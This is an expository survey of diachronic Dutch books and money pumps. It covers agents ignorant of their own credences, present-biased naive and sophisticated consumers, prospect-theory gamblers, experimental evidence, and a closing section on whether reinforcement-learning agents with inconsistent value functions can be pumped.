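Suppose the non-introspective agent can't draw that conclusion. She could still satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and staying at 0.5 even after heads, but this would make her worse off. If someone offered her a ticket tomorrow for $0.60 that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, she would buy it after heads and gain $0.40, but she wouldn't buy it if she ignored the coin. Raising her credence today doesn't work either. If she raised it to 0.75 and kept that credence after tails, her expected credence would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. Her current and expected credences would match only if she were certain, before the toss, that the coin would land heads.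 Zollman and Dorst conclude that if she can only remain exploitable or throw away information, it isn't obvious that remaining exploitable is worse.

They also leave open which set-up is fair. If the agent can't learn from her own actions, then requiring the bookmaker to share her limits suggests that he shouldn't learn from her actions either, and he would have to fix his bets in advance. But most sensible people can learn from their own behaviour, at least in the way they learn from other people's. Excusing an agent who can't comes close to saying that anyone who is unable to satisfy Reflection may violate it.

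### An agent who does not trust herself

The non-introspective agent is safe from bets fixed in advance, but this depends on the details of her case. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* describes Jane, another agent without self-knowledge, whom such bets do exploit. Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% confident of each. She also thinks her credence is no evidence about the weather.

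A bookmaker offers Jane two tickets for $0.25 each. The wet ticket pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.4 and it rains. The dry ticket pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.6 and it stays dry.

Suppose her credence is in fact 0.6. The wet ticket is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = $0.30 to her and the dry one 0.4 × 0.5 = $0.20, so she buys only the wet one. But the wet ticket pays only if her credence is 0.4, so she loses $0.25. If her credence is instead 0.4, the values are reversed, so she buys only the dry ticket. That ticket pays only if her credence is 0.6, so she again loses $0.25.

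Jane and the coin agent differ in how much they trust their own opinions. The coin agent knows that if she is certain of heads, the coin landed heads. When Jane's credence in rain is 0.4, she is still only 40% confident of rain on the supposition that her credence is 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein report that, in general, an agent who distrusts herself in this way and maximises expected utility in the standard way can be exploited by some set of bets fixed in advance. This distrust can be reasonable, since someone who doesn't know what her opinions are may not know enough about them to rely on them. Jane could avoid exploitation as the coin agent does, by noticing which ticket she was about to buy, but only if she knew that she reliably acts on her credences.

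### When actions are noisy

People's actions may be an unreliable guide to their credences. On one hypothesis from cognitive science that Zollman and Dorst discuss, a person who has to act draws a few mental samples instead of consulting her credence directly. Each sample favours a claim with a probability equal to her credence in it, and she acts on the proportion of samples that favour it. Suppose she is 40% confident that a horse will win and draws five samples. At least three will favour the horse about 32% of the time, and she will then accept an even-money bet on it that her credence doesn't support. So if she accepts such a bet, she can't conclude that she is at least 50% confident.

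This means an agent can act once and still not know her own credences, but her ignorance may not last forever. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that her credence was 0.4 or 0.6. Accepting one even-money bet would make her about 68% confident that it was 0.6. If she accepted 14 out of 20 such bets, she would be more than 99% confident, provided her credence stayed the same and the noise in each decision was independent. An agent stays ignorant longest if she rarely acts, or if her opinions change before she has enough evidence about them.

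Noise also changes what a Dutch book can do. Return to the bettor at 0.75 and 0.75, who loses $0.50 if she buys both tickets. Suppose that she accepts each ticket only 80% of the time, independently of the other. For a fair coin, the possible results are:

| Tickets she buys | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | −$0.50 |
| Only the losing one | 16% | −$0.75 |
| Only the winning one | 16% | +$0.25 |
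| Neither | 4% | $0 |

She no longer faces a sure loss, since she breaks even or comes out ahead one time in five. But her average loss is 0.64 × $0.50 + 0.16 × $0.75 − 0.16 × $0.25 = $0.40. A biased coin would not change this average, because the bias would raise the value of one ticket by as much as it lowered the value of the other. Over 100 tosses, she would lose about $40, and she would very rarely lose less than $30.

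The same thing happens in the earlier example of 1,000 bets that each go through only 99% of the time. Suppose the agent sells each ticket for $1 and the winning one pays $1,001. She would lose $1 if every sale went through, and with the noise her average loss falls only to $0.99. The bookmaker's risk changes much more. He still makes a tiny profit on average, but one time in a hundred he fails to buy the winning ticket and loses about $989.

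Replacing the sure loss in the argument with an average loss creates a problem, because noise can make a coherent agent lose on average too. Suppose an agent's underlying credences are 0.75 in heads and 0.25 in tails, but they wobble a little when she bets, so that 30% of the time she would pay $0.78 for a ticket on heads and 30% of the time she would pay $0.28 for one on tails. A bookmaker who offers both tickets at those prices makes 0.3 × $0.06 = $0.018 per toss on average, whatever the coin's bias. The agent loses much less than the bettor at 0.75 and 0.75, but someone whose credences were only slightly incoherent might lose no more than she does. Zollman and Dorst say it is an open question whether average losses could sharply distinguish coherent agents from incoherent ones.

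They suggest setting the noise aside and asking whether the agent would face a sure loss if she acted exactly on her underlying credences. But it is hard to say what the bookmaker should know in this imagined case. If he and the agent both know that the noise is gone, both can again infer her credences from her actions, so she is no longer ignorant of them. If he knows nothing about her credences, he can't exploit even the bettor at 0.75 and 0.75. They consider letting him know her credences today but learn nothing about them tomorrow. He would in effect have to fix his bets in advance, and the non-introspective agent would count as coherent. They concede that someone might suspect them of choosing this rule to get that result.

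### A bookmaker who misreads the agent

Noise also makes an agent's credences harder for the exploiter to work out. Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that the standard Dutch book against people who violate Reflection works only if the bookmaker is never wrong about their credences.

An example from Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, shows what can go wrong for him. Early in the evening, Delia is 70% confident that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and 90% confident of it, and she sensibly doesn't treat this as evidence about kebabs. The bookmaker plans three bets:

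1. Now, he sells her for £0.04 a ticket that pays £0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9.
2. Also now, he buys from her for £0.70 a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy. He gets his money back if her credence at ten isn't 0.9.
3. At ten, if her credence is 0.9, he sells her for £0.90 a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy.

If her credence never reaches 0.9, she loses the £0.04 she paid for the first ticket. If it does, she gains £0.16 on the first bet and loses a total of £0.20 on the other two, so she again loses £0.04 overall.

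Suppose that at ten she is drunk and 90% confident, but she hides it. The bookmaker thinks her credence hasn't changed, so he doesn't offer the third bet. If kebabs turn out to be unhealthy, she keeps his £0.70 as well as the £0.16, and ends the evening £0.86 ahead.

Rescorla proves a more general result, which allows that the agent and the bookmaker may both become certain of something false, including about the agent's own credences. If this can happen, someone who violates Reflection faces no sure loss, provided that her initial credences obey the laws of probability and that she updates them in the standard way on whatever she becomes certain of. But she may still be likely to lose money. For example, a bookmaker who misread Delia on only a few evenings in a thousand would still expect to make money from her.

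### Is it irrational not to know one's own credences?

Some philosophers have argued that a lack of self-knowledge alone leads to a sure loss. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, but she is only 80% confident that this is her credence. She will therefore sell a ticket for £0.80 that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75. Because her credence is 0.75, she has to pay the £1 and loses £0.20. A bookmaker who knew only her credences could tell that she would accept this bet and lose it. Soshichi Uchii used bets like this in 1973 to argue that a coherent agent must be certain of her own credences.

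Roush replies that Charlotte is no worse off than someone who bets on a coin that has already landed under a cup. She may be bound to lose, but only because she doesn't know the result. When we test whether an agent's credences expose her to a sure loss, we should hold fixed the credence that sets her price for the bet, which is 0.8 in Charlotte's case. The bet is about her credence about London, so we should let that credence vary, as we would the result of the coin toss. She then wins in some possibilities. Rescorla accepts this reply.

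Mahtani reaches the same verdict by redefining a Dutch book. On her definition, a set of bets shows that an agent is incoherent only if the agent would lose money whatever the non-logical words in the bets meant. Suppose Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He will pay £1.10 in total for a ticket on each claim, and exactly one ticket will pay £1. He loses £0.10 even if "whales" means fish and "mammals" means pencils, so he is incoherent. Charlotte's loss, however, depends on what "credence" means. If it meant half of what we call credence, the statement that her credence is 0.75 would be false, and she would keep the £0.80.

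In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust objects that the definition misses some obvious failures of rationality, such as doubting that nothing can be red and green all over, because these don't violate any law of logic. Pust also objects that the definition may not excuse Charlotte. Logics of credence treat "my credence now" as a logical expression, much like "not". If these count as logic, the bookmaker can see that one of Charlotte's credences is about another, and that she is wrong about that other credence, without knowing what either has to do with London.

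Rescorla agrees with Mahtani's conclusion but objects that people bet on definite claims, not on strings of words that might have meant something else. This objection seems right, which leaves Roush's argument as the better defence of Charlotte. But Roush's argument doesn't show that Charlotte's ignorance is entirely blameless. Pust points out that people can't introspect their blood group and that nobody's rationality depends on knowing it, whereas we do expect people to have some idea of what they think. Even if Charlotte is at fault for not knowing her credence, her £0.20 loss doesn't show it.

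### When learning one's credence should change it

Self-Respect is the seemingly plausible principle that a person who supposes her credence in something is 0.6 should, on that supposition, have a credence of 0.6 in it. Roush argues that the principle is safe only for people who know their own credences. Suppose Charlotte's credence about London is 0.75, but she is certain that it is 0.6. Self-Respect and the laws of probability then require her credence to be 0.6. Since it is actually 0.75, she has two prices for the same bet, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference.

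Roush proposes a more general principle, No Gratuitous Interference, under which Charlotte's credence in a claim should not change merely because she supposes that she has some particular credence in it. Her credence about London would stay at 0.75 whatever she believed that credence to be. She would still be wrong about her own credence, but she would never have two prices for the same ticket. The two principles give the same answer for a person who is right about her own credences.

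The principle applies only when an agent has no further views about how her credences relate to the facts. This helps explain why the coin agent is worse off than Charlotte. The coin agent knows that she will be certain if the coin lands heads and unsure if it lands tails, so if she found out her credence, she could work out how the coin landed. Charlotte would learn nothing about London by finding out hers. Not knowing one's own credence does more harm when the credence is evidence about what one is betting on.

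Roush adds that doubt about oneself can be useful. Suppose a manager might have an unconscious bias against women. If she is certain that she has none, she takes no precautions. If she is unsure, she has someone remove the names from job applications, which takes a little effort but prevents the bias from doing harm. In Roush's illustrative numbers, the certain manager scores 4 if she is right and −3 if she is wrong, while the doubtful manager scores 1 if she has no bias and 3 if she has one. The doubtful manager therefore does better on average whenever the chance of bias is above one in three. She only needs to suspect a bias and change how she chooses, even if she never finds out whether she has one.

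### Acting on credences one does not know

Isaacs and Levinstein, however, hold that a rational agent shouldn't choose an option if her own credences, preferences and available actions guarantee that it will turn out worse than the alternative. Charlotte's bet breaks this rule, even though standard decision theory recommends taking the bet.

They therefore propose self-confident decision theory. An agent's choice already depends on her actual credences, whether or not she knows what they are, so a decision rule can use the credences she would have if she were certain of her actual ones. Under such a rule, Charlotte refuses to sell her ticket for less than £1, even though she remains only 80% confident about her own credence.

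The rule also protects Jane. If her credence in rain is 0.6, then under the rule it counts as settled that her credence isn't 0.4. The wet ticket is then worthless to her and the dry one is worth $0.40, so she buys the dry one for $0.25. This is an ordinary gamble: she loses $0.25 if it rains and gains $0.75 if it doesn't. The coin agent would act as though she were certain of tails if the coin landed tails, without first having to see herself refuse a bet.

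This can look bizarre from the agent's point of view. A self-confident agent would bet her life that her credences are what they are, just to gain a nickel. She would win, but she might well expect to die and not know why she had accepted the bet. Decision theory is supposed to offer guidance, and she can't follow advice based on facts she doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard decision theory has the same problem, because it too requires people to act on credences they may not know.

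Their proposal is easier to accept for an agent that someone is designing. They imagine a builder who can't make a robot, Hal, certain of its own credences but can choose how Hal gets from its credences to its actions. The builder should make that process self-confident, since Hal would then get the benefits of self-knowledge without having it. But this works only if the process uses Hal's actual credences. If noise distorts them before the process uses them, Hal will act with complete confidence on a credence it doesn't have.

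## Does self-knowledge protect an agent whose preferences change over time?

Gustafsson stipulated that the job candidate's preferences stay the same through every offer, but many people's preferences change over time. Someone may sincerely want to start saving next month and, when next month comes, want to start the month after. Her preferences at any one moment can be coherent, but they conflict with the ones she will have later. To protect herself, she has to predict those later preferences.

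Economists have studied this problem mostly in people who give extra weight to the present. In *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, Freeman (2016) traces the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote about it in the 1950s. In this setting, a naive person expects her later selves to share her current preferences.

The standard model of present bias values a series of benefits and costs like this:

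value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's benefit or burden, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. The factor δ measures ordinary patience and applies equally to every one-period delay. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight on everything after the present. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 gives tomorrow and the day after equal weight, each half as much as today. When tomorrow comes, she will give that day full weight and the following day half.

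### One loan and four borrowers

Suppose a borrower with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can take a loan that gives her a benefit of 6 now and lets her repay either 10 at date 1 or 15 at date 2. Today, she discounts these repayments to 5 and 7.5, so the loan is worth taking only if she will repay early.

At date 1, however, repaying 10 is an immediate cost and feels like 10, while deferring still feels like 7.5. She will defer, whatever she planned. Whether she signs depends on the value of β she expects to have at date 1:

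| β she expects to have | Cost of deferring, as she predicts it will feel at date 1 | Prediction | Decision today | What she repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 15 | Will repay 10 | Signs, since 6 exceeds 5 | 15 |
| 0.8 (partly aware) | 12 | Will repay 10 | Signs, since 6 exceeds 5 | 15 |
| 0.6 (partly aware) | 9 | Will defer | Declines, since 6 is below 7.5 | Nothing |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 7.5 | Will defer | Declines, since 6 is below 7.5 | Nothing |

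The borrower who expects a β of 0.8 knows that she is biased and roughly by how much. This knowledge doesn't help her, because her prediction changes only if she expects a β below two thirds.

A lender who understands this can catch more cautious borrowers by making the deferred payment larger. If the deferred payment is 18, a borrower who expects a β of 0.6 predicts that deferring will feel like paying 10.8, so she expects to repay 10 and signs. At date 1, deferring actually feels like paying 9, so she defers and owes 18, more than she would have owed if she had known less about her bias. She will defer whenever the later payment is below 20, so some payment just under 20 will catch any borrower who underestimates this bias, even slightly.

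These borrowers are exploited in the sense that, by the preferences they had when they signed, they would have been better off refusing the loan. But the loan isn't strictly a money pump, because the borrower doesn't end up back where she started. She has had a benefit of 6 that she wouldn't otherwise have had.

### Ending up with less every day

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example that does meet the strict definition. A naive consumer with β = 0.5 will have three units to consume on day 1, two on day 2 and one on day 3. Her satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A trader with no competitors makes her an offer on day 1 and another on day 2.

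| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

On day 1, she cares equally about days 2 and 3, so she gives up a little to even out what she has on those days. On day 2, she cares twice as much about day 2 as about day 3, so she gives up a little more to undo the change. She now has less on every day than she started with. Each trade leaves her indifferent at these exact figures, but the trader could improve each offer slightly and still make a profit.

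A sophisticated consumer avoids exploitation. She knows that on day 2 she would undo any evening-out, so she won't pay for it on day 1. Laibson shows that the trader cannot persuade her to accept a bundle cheaper than the one she already has.

Whether she escapes exploitation, though, depends on which offers the trader can make. Suppose a sophisticated borrower already owes 10 at date 1 and has no right to defer. A trader tells her that at date 1 he will offer to pay the 10 for her in exchange for 15 at date 2, unless she pays him 1 now to stay away. She knows she would accept the later offer. Today, accepting it feels like a cost of 7.5, while paying him 1 now and repaying the 10 on time feels like a cost of 6. So she pays him, which leaves her 1 poorer and still owing the 10. A naive borrower would refuse to pay him because she expects to turn down the later offer.

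This trick also catches sophisticated agents with cyclic preferences. A trader who cared only about profit might not use it here, since he would make 5 by keeping quiet until date 1. The borrower would then defer, and her foresight would not help, because she would have had nothing to decline at the start. To keep her money in both cases, she would have to be resolute and repay on time.

### Competition as a substitute for self-knowledge

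In Laibson's example the consumer loses because only one trader makes her offers. Suppose instead that traders compete until units on different days exchange one for one. On day 1 she swaps her 3, 2 and 1 units for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on day 2 she swaps back without losing anything. At these prices no trade can reduce her total of 6, so she can't end up with less on every day.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone trades at prices that clear the markets, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds even if her preferences change over time, and however mistaken she is about her own future behaviour. Her preferences must be time-separable, meaning that her total satisfaction is the sum of her satisfaction at each date. A monopolist could still exploit her.

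The result also requires trading to be cheap. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that in markets with transaction costs, such losses are plausible only when people mispredict their own behaviour. If each swap in the example cost a small fee, the naive consumer would pay it twice to get back to where she began, while a sophisticated one would see no point in making the first swap.

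Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, offer a condition that doesn't require time-separable preferences. They look for cases where naive and sophisticated consumers would buy the same things at every set of prices, and where a single unchanging utility function would explain those purchases. Self-knowledge makes no difference to what these consumers do in a competitive market. They can't trade themselves into poverty in a market, even though they keep revising their plans. Logarithmic preferences, like those in Laibson's example, are one such case.

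Avoiding a money pump is a low standard, however. Laibson also considers a sophisticated consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. She knows that on day 2 she will divide whatever is left two to one in favour of that day. If she consumed only 2.5 units on day 1, she would end up with about 2.33 on day 2 and 1.17 on day 3. She therefore consumes 3 units on day 1, which leaves 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

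The sophisticated consumer still has a total of 6, so nobody has taken anything from her. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she is worse off than if the market had been closed. A naive consumer would end up with the same 3, 2 and 1. The sophisticated consumer needs a way to bind herself and, unlike the naive one, would know to buy it. Laibson adds that it would work only if no third party could offer to undo it on day 2.

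### Long contracts that favour the naive

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) finds that competition can make long contracts less harmful to a naive person than short ones, even though a long contract gives a firm more chances to profit from her mistakes.

They begin with a consumer who has an income of 1 to spread over three periods. Her β is 0.5, her δ is 1, she is completely naive, and her satisfaction in each period is the square root of what she consumes. If she could choose a fixed schedule today, she would take 2/3 now and 1/6 in each later period. A firm offers her a flexible contract instead. She gets about 0.30 now, and in period 2 she may choose between two options:

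- **Baseline:** nothing in period 2 and 1.85 in period 3.
- **Alternative:** 0.30 in period 2 and 0.09 in period 3.

The baseline offers more than her entire income, which the firm can afford because she will never take it. She expects to wait for the 1.85, so the contract looks exactly as good to her as her fixed schedule. In period 2, she takes the alternative, and the firm keeps about 0.32 of her income.

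Competing firms would bid that profit away by giving her better terms. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that in equilibrium she consumes as though she had no present bias, except that she gives the last period too little weight. In the example, she consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in the three periods. In a longer contract, she plans in each period to cut back in the next one, but keeps putting it off. Only her consumption in the last period is too low, and that period matters less as the contract gets longer. If satisfaction has an upper limit and δ is below 1, her loss from present bias shrinks towards zero.

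A sophisticated consumer loses even though she doesn't mispredict her own choice. She knows she would take the alternative, so she signs a fixed contract that gives her what she wants today, which is too much immediate consumption. In the three-period example, she consumes 2/3 of the total in the first period and 1/6 in each of the other two. If we weight the periods equally to remove present bias, her total satisfaction is about 1.63, compared with 1.67 for the naive consumer and 1.73 for an even split.

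This comparison measures welfare by what economists call long-run preferences, in which β is 1. Most of the literature uses this standard, but others are possible. The sophisticated consumer gets the better deal if welfare is measured by her preferences on the day she signs.

The equilibrium is the same whether a consumer is unaware of her bias or underestimates it only slightly, as in the earlier example of the lender who sets the deferred payment just under 20.

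The result holds even if consumers can walk away from their contracts, but it requires that firms know how biased each consumer is and that consumers cannot sign with several firms at once. If a monopolist writes the contract, the naive consumer ends up worse off by her long-run preferences than if she had refused it. The result also reverses when the contract is for unpleasant work. The naive consumer then keeps pushing effort into the next period and behaves even less patiently than a sophisticated person with the same bias.

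### What self-knowledge can cost

Self-knowledge can also make someone give up too early, as in this example of a pattern Freeman describes. A person with β = 0.5, who values any delayed reward at half its size, may take only one of three rewards: 6 today, 10 tomorrow or 16 the day after. Today she would prefer to wait for the 16, which feels like 8. But tomorrow the 10 will feel like 10 and the 16 like 8, so she would take the 10. If she foresees this, she takes the 6 today, because the 10 feels like only 5 today.

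The naive person waits for the 16 but ends up with 10. The sophisticated person sees that waiting would get her only the 10, which feels like 5 today, so she takes the 6. If the 10 weren't on offer, she would wait and get 16, so having an option she never uses leaves her with 10 less. As with the contracts, whether she does better than the naive person depends on which preferences we use to judge, since 6 today is worth more to her today than 10 tomorrow.

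Gambling is a more extreme example, in which preferences change because of how people treat probabilities. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people feel losses more strongly than gains and give too much weight to unlikely, extreme outcomes. Suppose a gambler treats a 5% chance of winning as though it were 13%, treats a 95% chance of losing as though it were 85%, and minds losing a dollar 2.25 times as much as she enjoys winning one. A game gives her a 5% chance of winning $16 and a 95% chance of losing $1. She would lose 15 cents on average, but the game looks good to her because she weighs the possible gain at 0.13 × 16 = 2.08 and the possible loss at only 0.85 × 2.25 = 1.91.

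She can build a gamble like this out of many small, slightly unfavourable bets by planning to stop once she is down $1 or up $16. Usually she soon loses the dollar. But the same plan then looks just as good from her new position, so she keeps playing.

Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, prove that a naive gambler of this sort never stops, even when the odds are heavily against her, so in a casino she plays until she is bankrupt. No one has to trick her, because she makes each new plan herself. The same reasoning implies that a naive investor who holds an option to buy an asset never uses it, even when using it would bring an immediate profit.

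The proof assumes that the gambler's distortion of probabilities is strong enough to outweigh her dislike of losses, and that small, lopsided gambles are always available. The second assumption fails in Barberis (2009), *A Model of Casino Gambling*, where the gambler makes at most five even-money bets. Near the end, too few bets remain to build a lopsided gamble, so she may stop. She typically plans to quit if she loses and carry on if she wins, and then does the reverse. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive gambler may also choose to stop if she can leave some decisions to chance.

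A sophisticated gambler likes the plan of quitting after a small loss, but she knows she wouldn't quit, and she has no way to make herself. Strack and Ebert show in *Never, Ever Getting Started* that for most versions of prospect theory she never gambles at all. Her self-knowledge protects her from ruin at the casino, but it also keeps her from ever investing in the stock market, however high the expected gains. She misses investments she could have profited from if she had been able to trust herself to follow a plan. Someone with the same attitude to gains and losses who didn't distort probabilities would take more risks than she does.

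### Which type do people resemble?

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tested 50 students at the University of York on 12 decision problems involving risk. In one problem, students could take a ticket that paid £31 with probability 25% and £1 otherwise. If they turned it down, they had a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of then choosing between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

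Consider a student who would take the certain £30 if she got that far, but who at the start prefers a 20% chance of £50 to the ticket. The three types would act differently:

- **Naive:** she turns down the ticket, planning to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if she reaches the second choice. Overall she has a 25% chance of £30 and otherwise gets nothing. The ticket offered the same chances with £1 more in each case.
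- **Resolute:** she turns down the ticket and tries for the £50 as planned, which gives her a 20% chance of it overall.
- **Sophisticated:** she foresees that she would take the £30, so she takes the ticket.

Hey and Lotito recorded each student's choices and her bids for the right to play each problem. They didn't ask about plans, because the question might have prompted students to plan. The bids help identify naive students, who value a problem according to a plan that they won't carry out. Hey and Lotito then estimated which type best explained each student's 24 responses, allowing for random errors.

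The naive type fit 25 students best, the resolute type 20 and the sophisticated type only 5. But the types differ only for people who depart from expected utility theory, and just 28 students clearly did. Of those, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

Some of these classifications are weak. Hey and Lotito use one student as an example of the naive type, but the three explanations fit her almost equally well, and their formula gives only about a 34% probability that she was naive. They were also surprised by how many students were resolute. They suggest that the rules may have encouraged resolute choice, because students had to spend 15 minutes studying and practising each set of four problems before they played for money.

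In a later experiment, reported in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) asked people to divide a sum of money in two stages, with a random event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were myopic. Few were naive either, unlike in the earlier experiment, so the proportion of naive people seems to depend heavily on the task. Resolute choice was common in both experiments, although Gustafsson considers it irrational and most economic models leave it out.

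Both experiments involved risk, so they may be weak evidence about present bias. Researchers usually test for sophistication about present bias by offering people a free device that would bind them to a plan, which a sophisticated person should often want. Freeman cites experiments by Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in which 28% of people accepted, and by Kaur and colleagues (2010), in which 35% did. The rest may have been naive, but they may also have had no present bias, trusted themselves to keep to their plans, or wanted to stay flexible.

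Freeman proposes a test for naivety that doesn't require offering people a commitment. Suppose a professor extends an assignment's deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student expects to use the extra time well, so she starts later. A sophisticated student realises that she would put the work off until it clashed with her exams, so she may finish it sooner than under the old deadline. A student is at least partly naive if an extra opportunity that she doesn't use makes her finish later, and at least partly aware of what she would otherwise do if it makes her finish earlier.

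## Can a trained agent with a faulty value function be pumped?

The naive borrowers and gamblers lost money because they wrongly predicted their later preferences. Software that learns by trial and error can lose money because training may leave it with conflicting valuations.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers measuring how well it is doing. Many such agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. The agent can then look only one step ahead and pick the action with the highest value. If the values are accurate, it acts as though it had worked backwards from the end, because the values already account for later consequences. But an agent with inaccurate values may pay for a trade that gains it nothing.

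### Checking values one step at a time

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explains what a value function should look like using a number game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of four moves:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
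- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Each number has a point value, but the player receives only the points for the final number.

Backward induction solves the game. The player fills in a table with an entry for every number at every turn, giving the best score still reachable from there. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the entries should satisfy this condition:

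value of 23 at turn 5 = the largest of the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 at turn 6

This is an instance of the Bellman equation, which in this game requires each state's value to equal the best value reachable next. In games with rewards or fees along the way, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards.

Suppose the four entries for turn 6 are 40 for 23, 55 for 25, 30 for 22 and 48 for 70. The entry for 23 at turn 5 should then be 55, the highest of the four. If it is 60, at least one of the five entries is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Anyone can find this conflict without seeing the rest of the table or knowing how many points each number is worth. If every entry passes the check and the final entries match the points, the whole table is correct, and a player who always moves to the number with the highest value gets the best possible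 score.

Wentworth concludes that an agent whose values fail the check doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes. This is slightly too strong. If someone added 5 to every entry for turn 6, the equation would fail between turns 5 and 6, but the player would still make the same moves, because each choice compares entries from a single turn. A conflict between entries does harm only if it changes which move looks best.

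### Why the claim covers only final outcomes

Wentworth limits his claim to agents that care about where they end up. If rewards along the way are allowed, any table can pass the check, because one can work backwards from the last turn and choose rewards that make every entry correct. For example, an entry of 60 where the best next value is 55 is correct if the player earns 5 points for that move.

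The same freedom can explain away an apparent money pump. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, in which case it got what it wanted at each step. If it cared only about which item it had at the end, it wasted three pennies.

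The limit may exclude much of what we would call pursuing a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tested measures of goal-directedness on agents that had learned to drive a simulated taxi. The researchers changed 70 to 80 of each agent's actions so that it got stuck in loops and was no longer optimal for any value function. This made the agents incoherent by Wentworth's definition, but their trained classifiers for goal-directedness still rated the changed agents about as goal-directed as the originals. The researchers concluded that the assumption of no payoff before the end is very strong.

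Failing Wentworth's test also doesn't make an agent exploitable. A follow-up essay, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. This policy is best for a goal about the final state only if the goal treats all final states as equally good. But nobody can pump this agent, because it never moves, just as nobody can pump a job candidate who refuses every swap.

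### Which faults allow a pump?

Suppose an agent has one fixed value for each of three goods, and trades whenever the new good's value exceeds the old one's by more than the fee. It values A at 10, B at 12 and C at 14, although A would serve it best. It will mistakenly pay to swap A for C, but it won't then pay to swap back to A.

No other choice of three numbers would help the trader. The gains from going round the loop A, C, B, A always cancel out:

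(value of C − value of A) + (value of B − value of C) + (value of A − value of B) = 0

With a fee of 0.5, the agent makes all three trades only if each gain is above 0.5, and three such gains can't add up to zero. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) gives a more general version of this point for settings with discounting. When all the step-by-step changes come from a single value function, their total along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends, so any part that depends on the route around a cycle can't come from such a function.

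The table for the number game is less restrictive because it has separate entries for each turn. The entries for any one turn can't produce a cycle, since they again give each good a single value. But if C has a higher value than A on turn 1, B has a higher value than C on turn 2, and A has a higher value than B on turn 3, the agent can trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, completing the cycle once.

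The agent is more vulnerable if its values depend on what it holds now. In Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, the agent learns a separate value for each action in each state, so nothing guarantees that its values for "swap A for C" and "keep C" are consistent. Whichever good the agent holds, it can value swapping more than keeping.

### Five trades and a lesson

Suppose an agent can either keep the good it holds, which ends the game and is worth 10, or pay 0.5 to swap it. The trader will always swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The agent correctly values keeping any of the goods at 10, but it values each swap at 11. A swap is actually worth 9.5, because the best the agent can do after paying 0.5 is keep the new good.

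An agent that no longer learns will always swap, because 11 is more than 10. It pays 1.5 for every lap, and nothing in its values will make it stop while it can still pay.

Now let the agent learn from each result. After every swap, it replaces the value of that swap with what it has just found:

new value = −0.5 + the higher of the values of keeping and swapping the new good

The fee counts as a negative reward, later results count as much as immediate ones, and the agent keeps what it has if the two options tie. Starting with A, it makes these trades:

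| Trade | Swap | Value before | Best value at the next step | Value after | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for C | 11 | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | C for B | 11 | 11 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | B for A | 11 | 10.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | A for C | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | C for B | 10.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

The agent now has B, and it values both keeping B and swapping it for A at 10. It keeps B and the game ends. It has paid 2.5 for a good worth no more to it than the one it started with.

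The agent never recognised that its values were inconsistent. After the third trade it was back at A and 1.5 poorer, but it had no record of having been there before. It never compared the three swaps with one another, and it didn't know which offers were coming. Each update compared the value of one swap with what the agent found next, and this was enough to end the pump.

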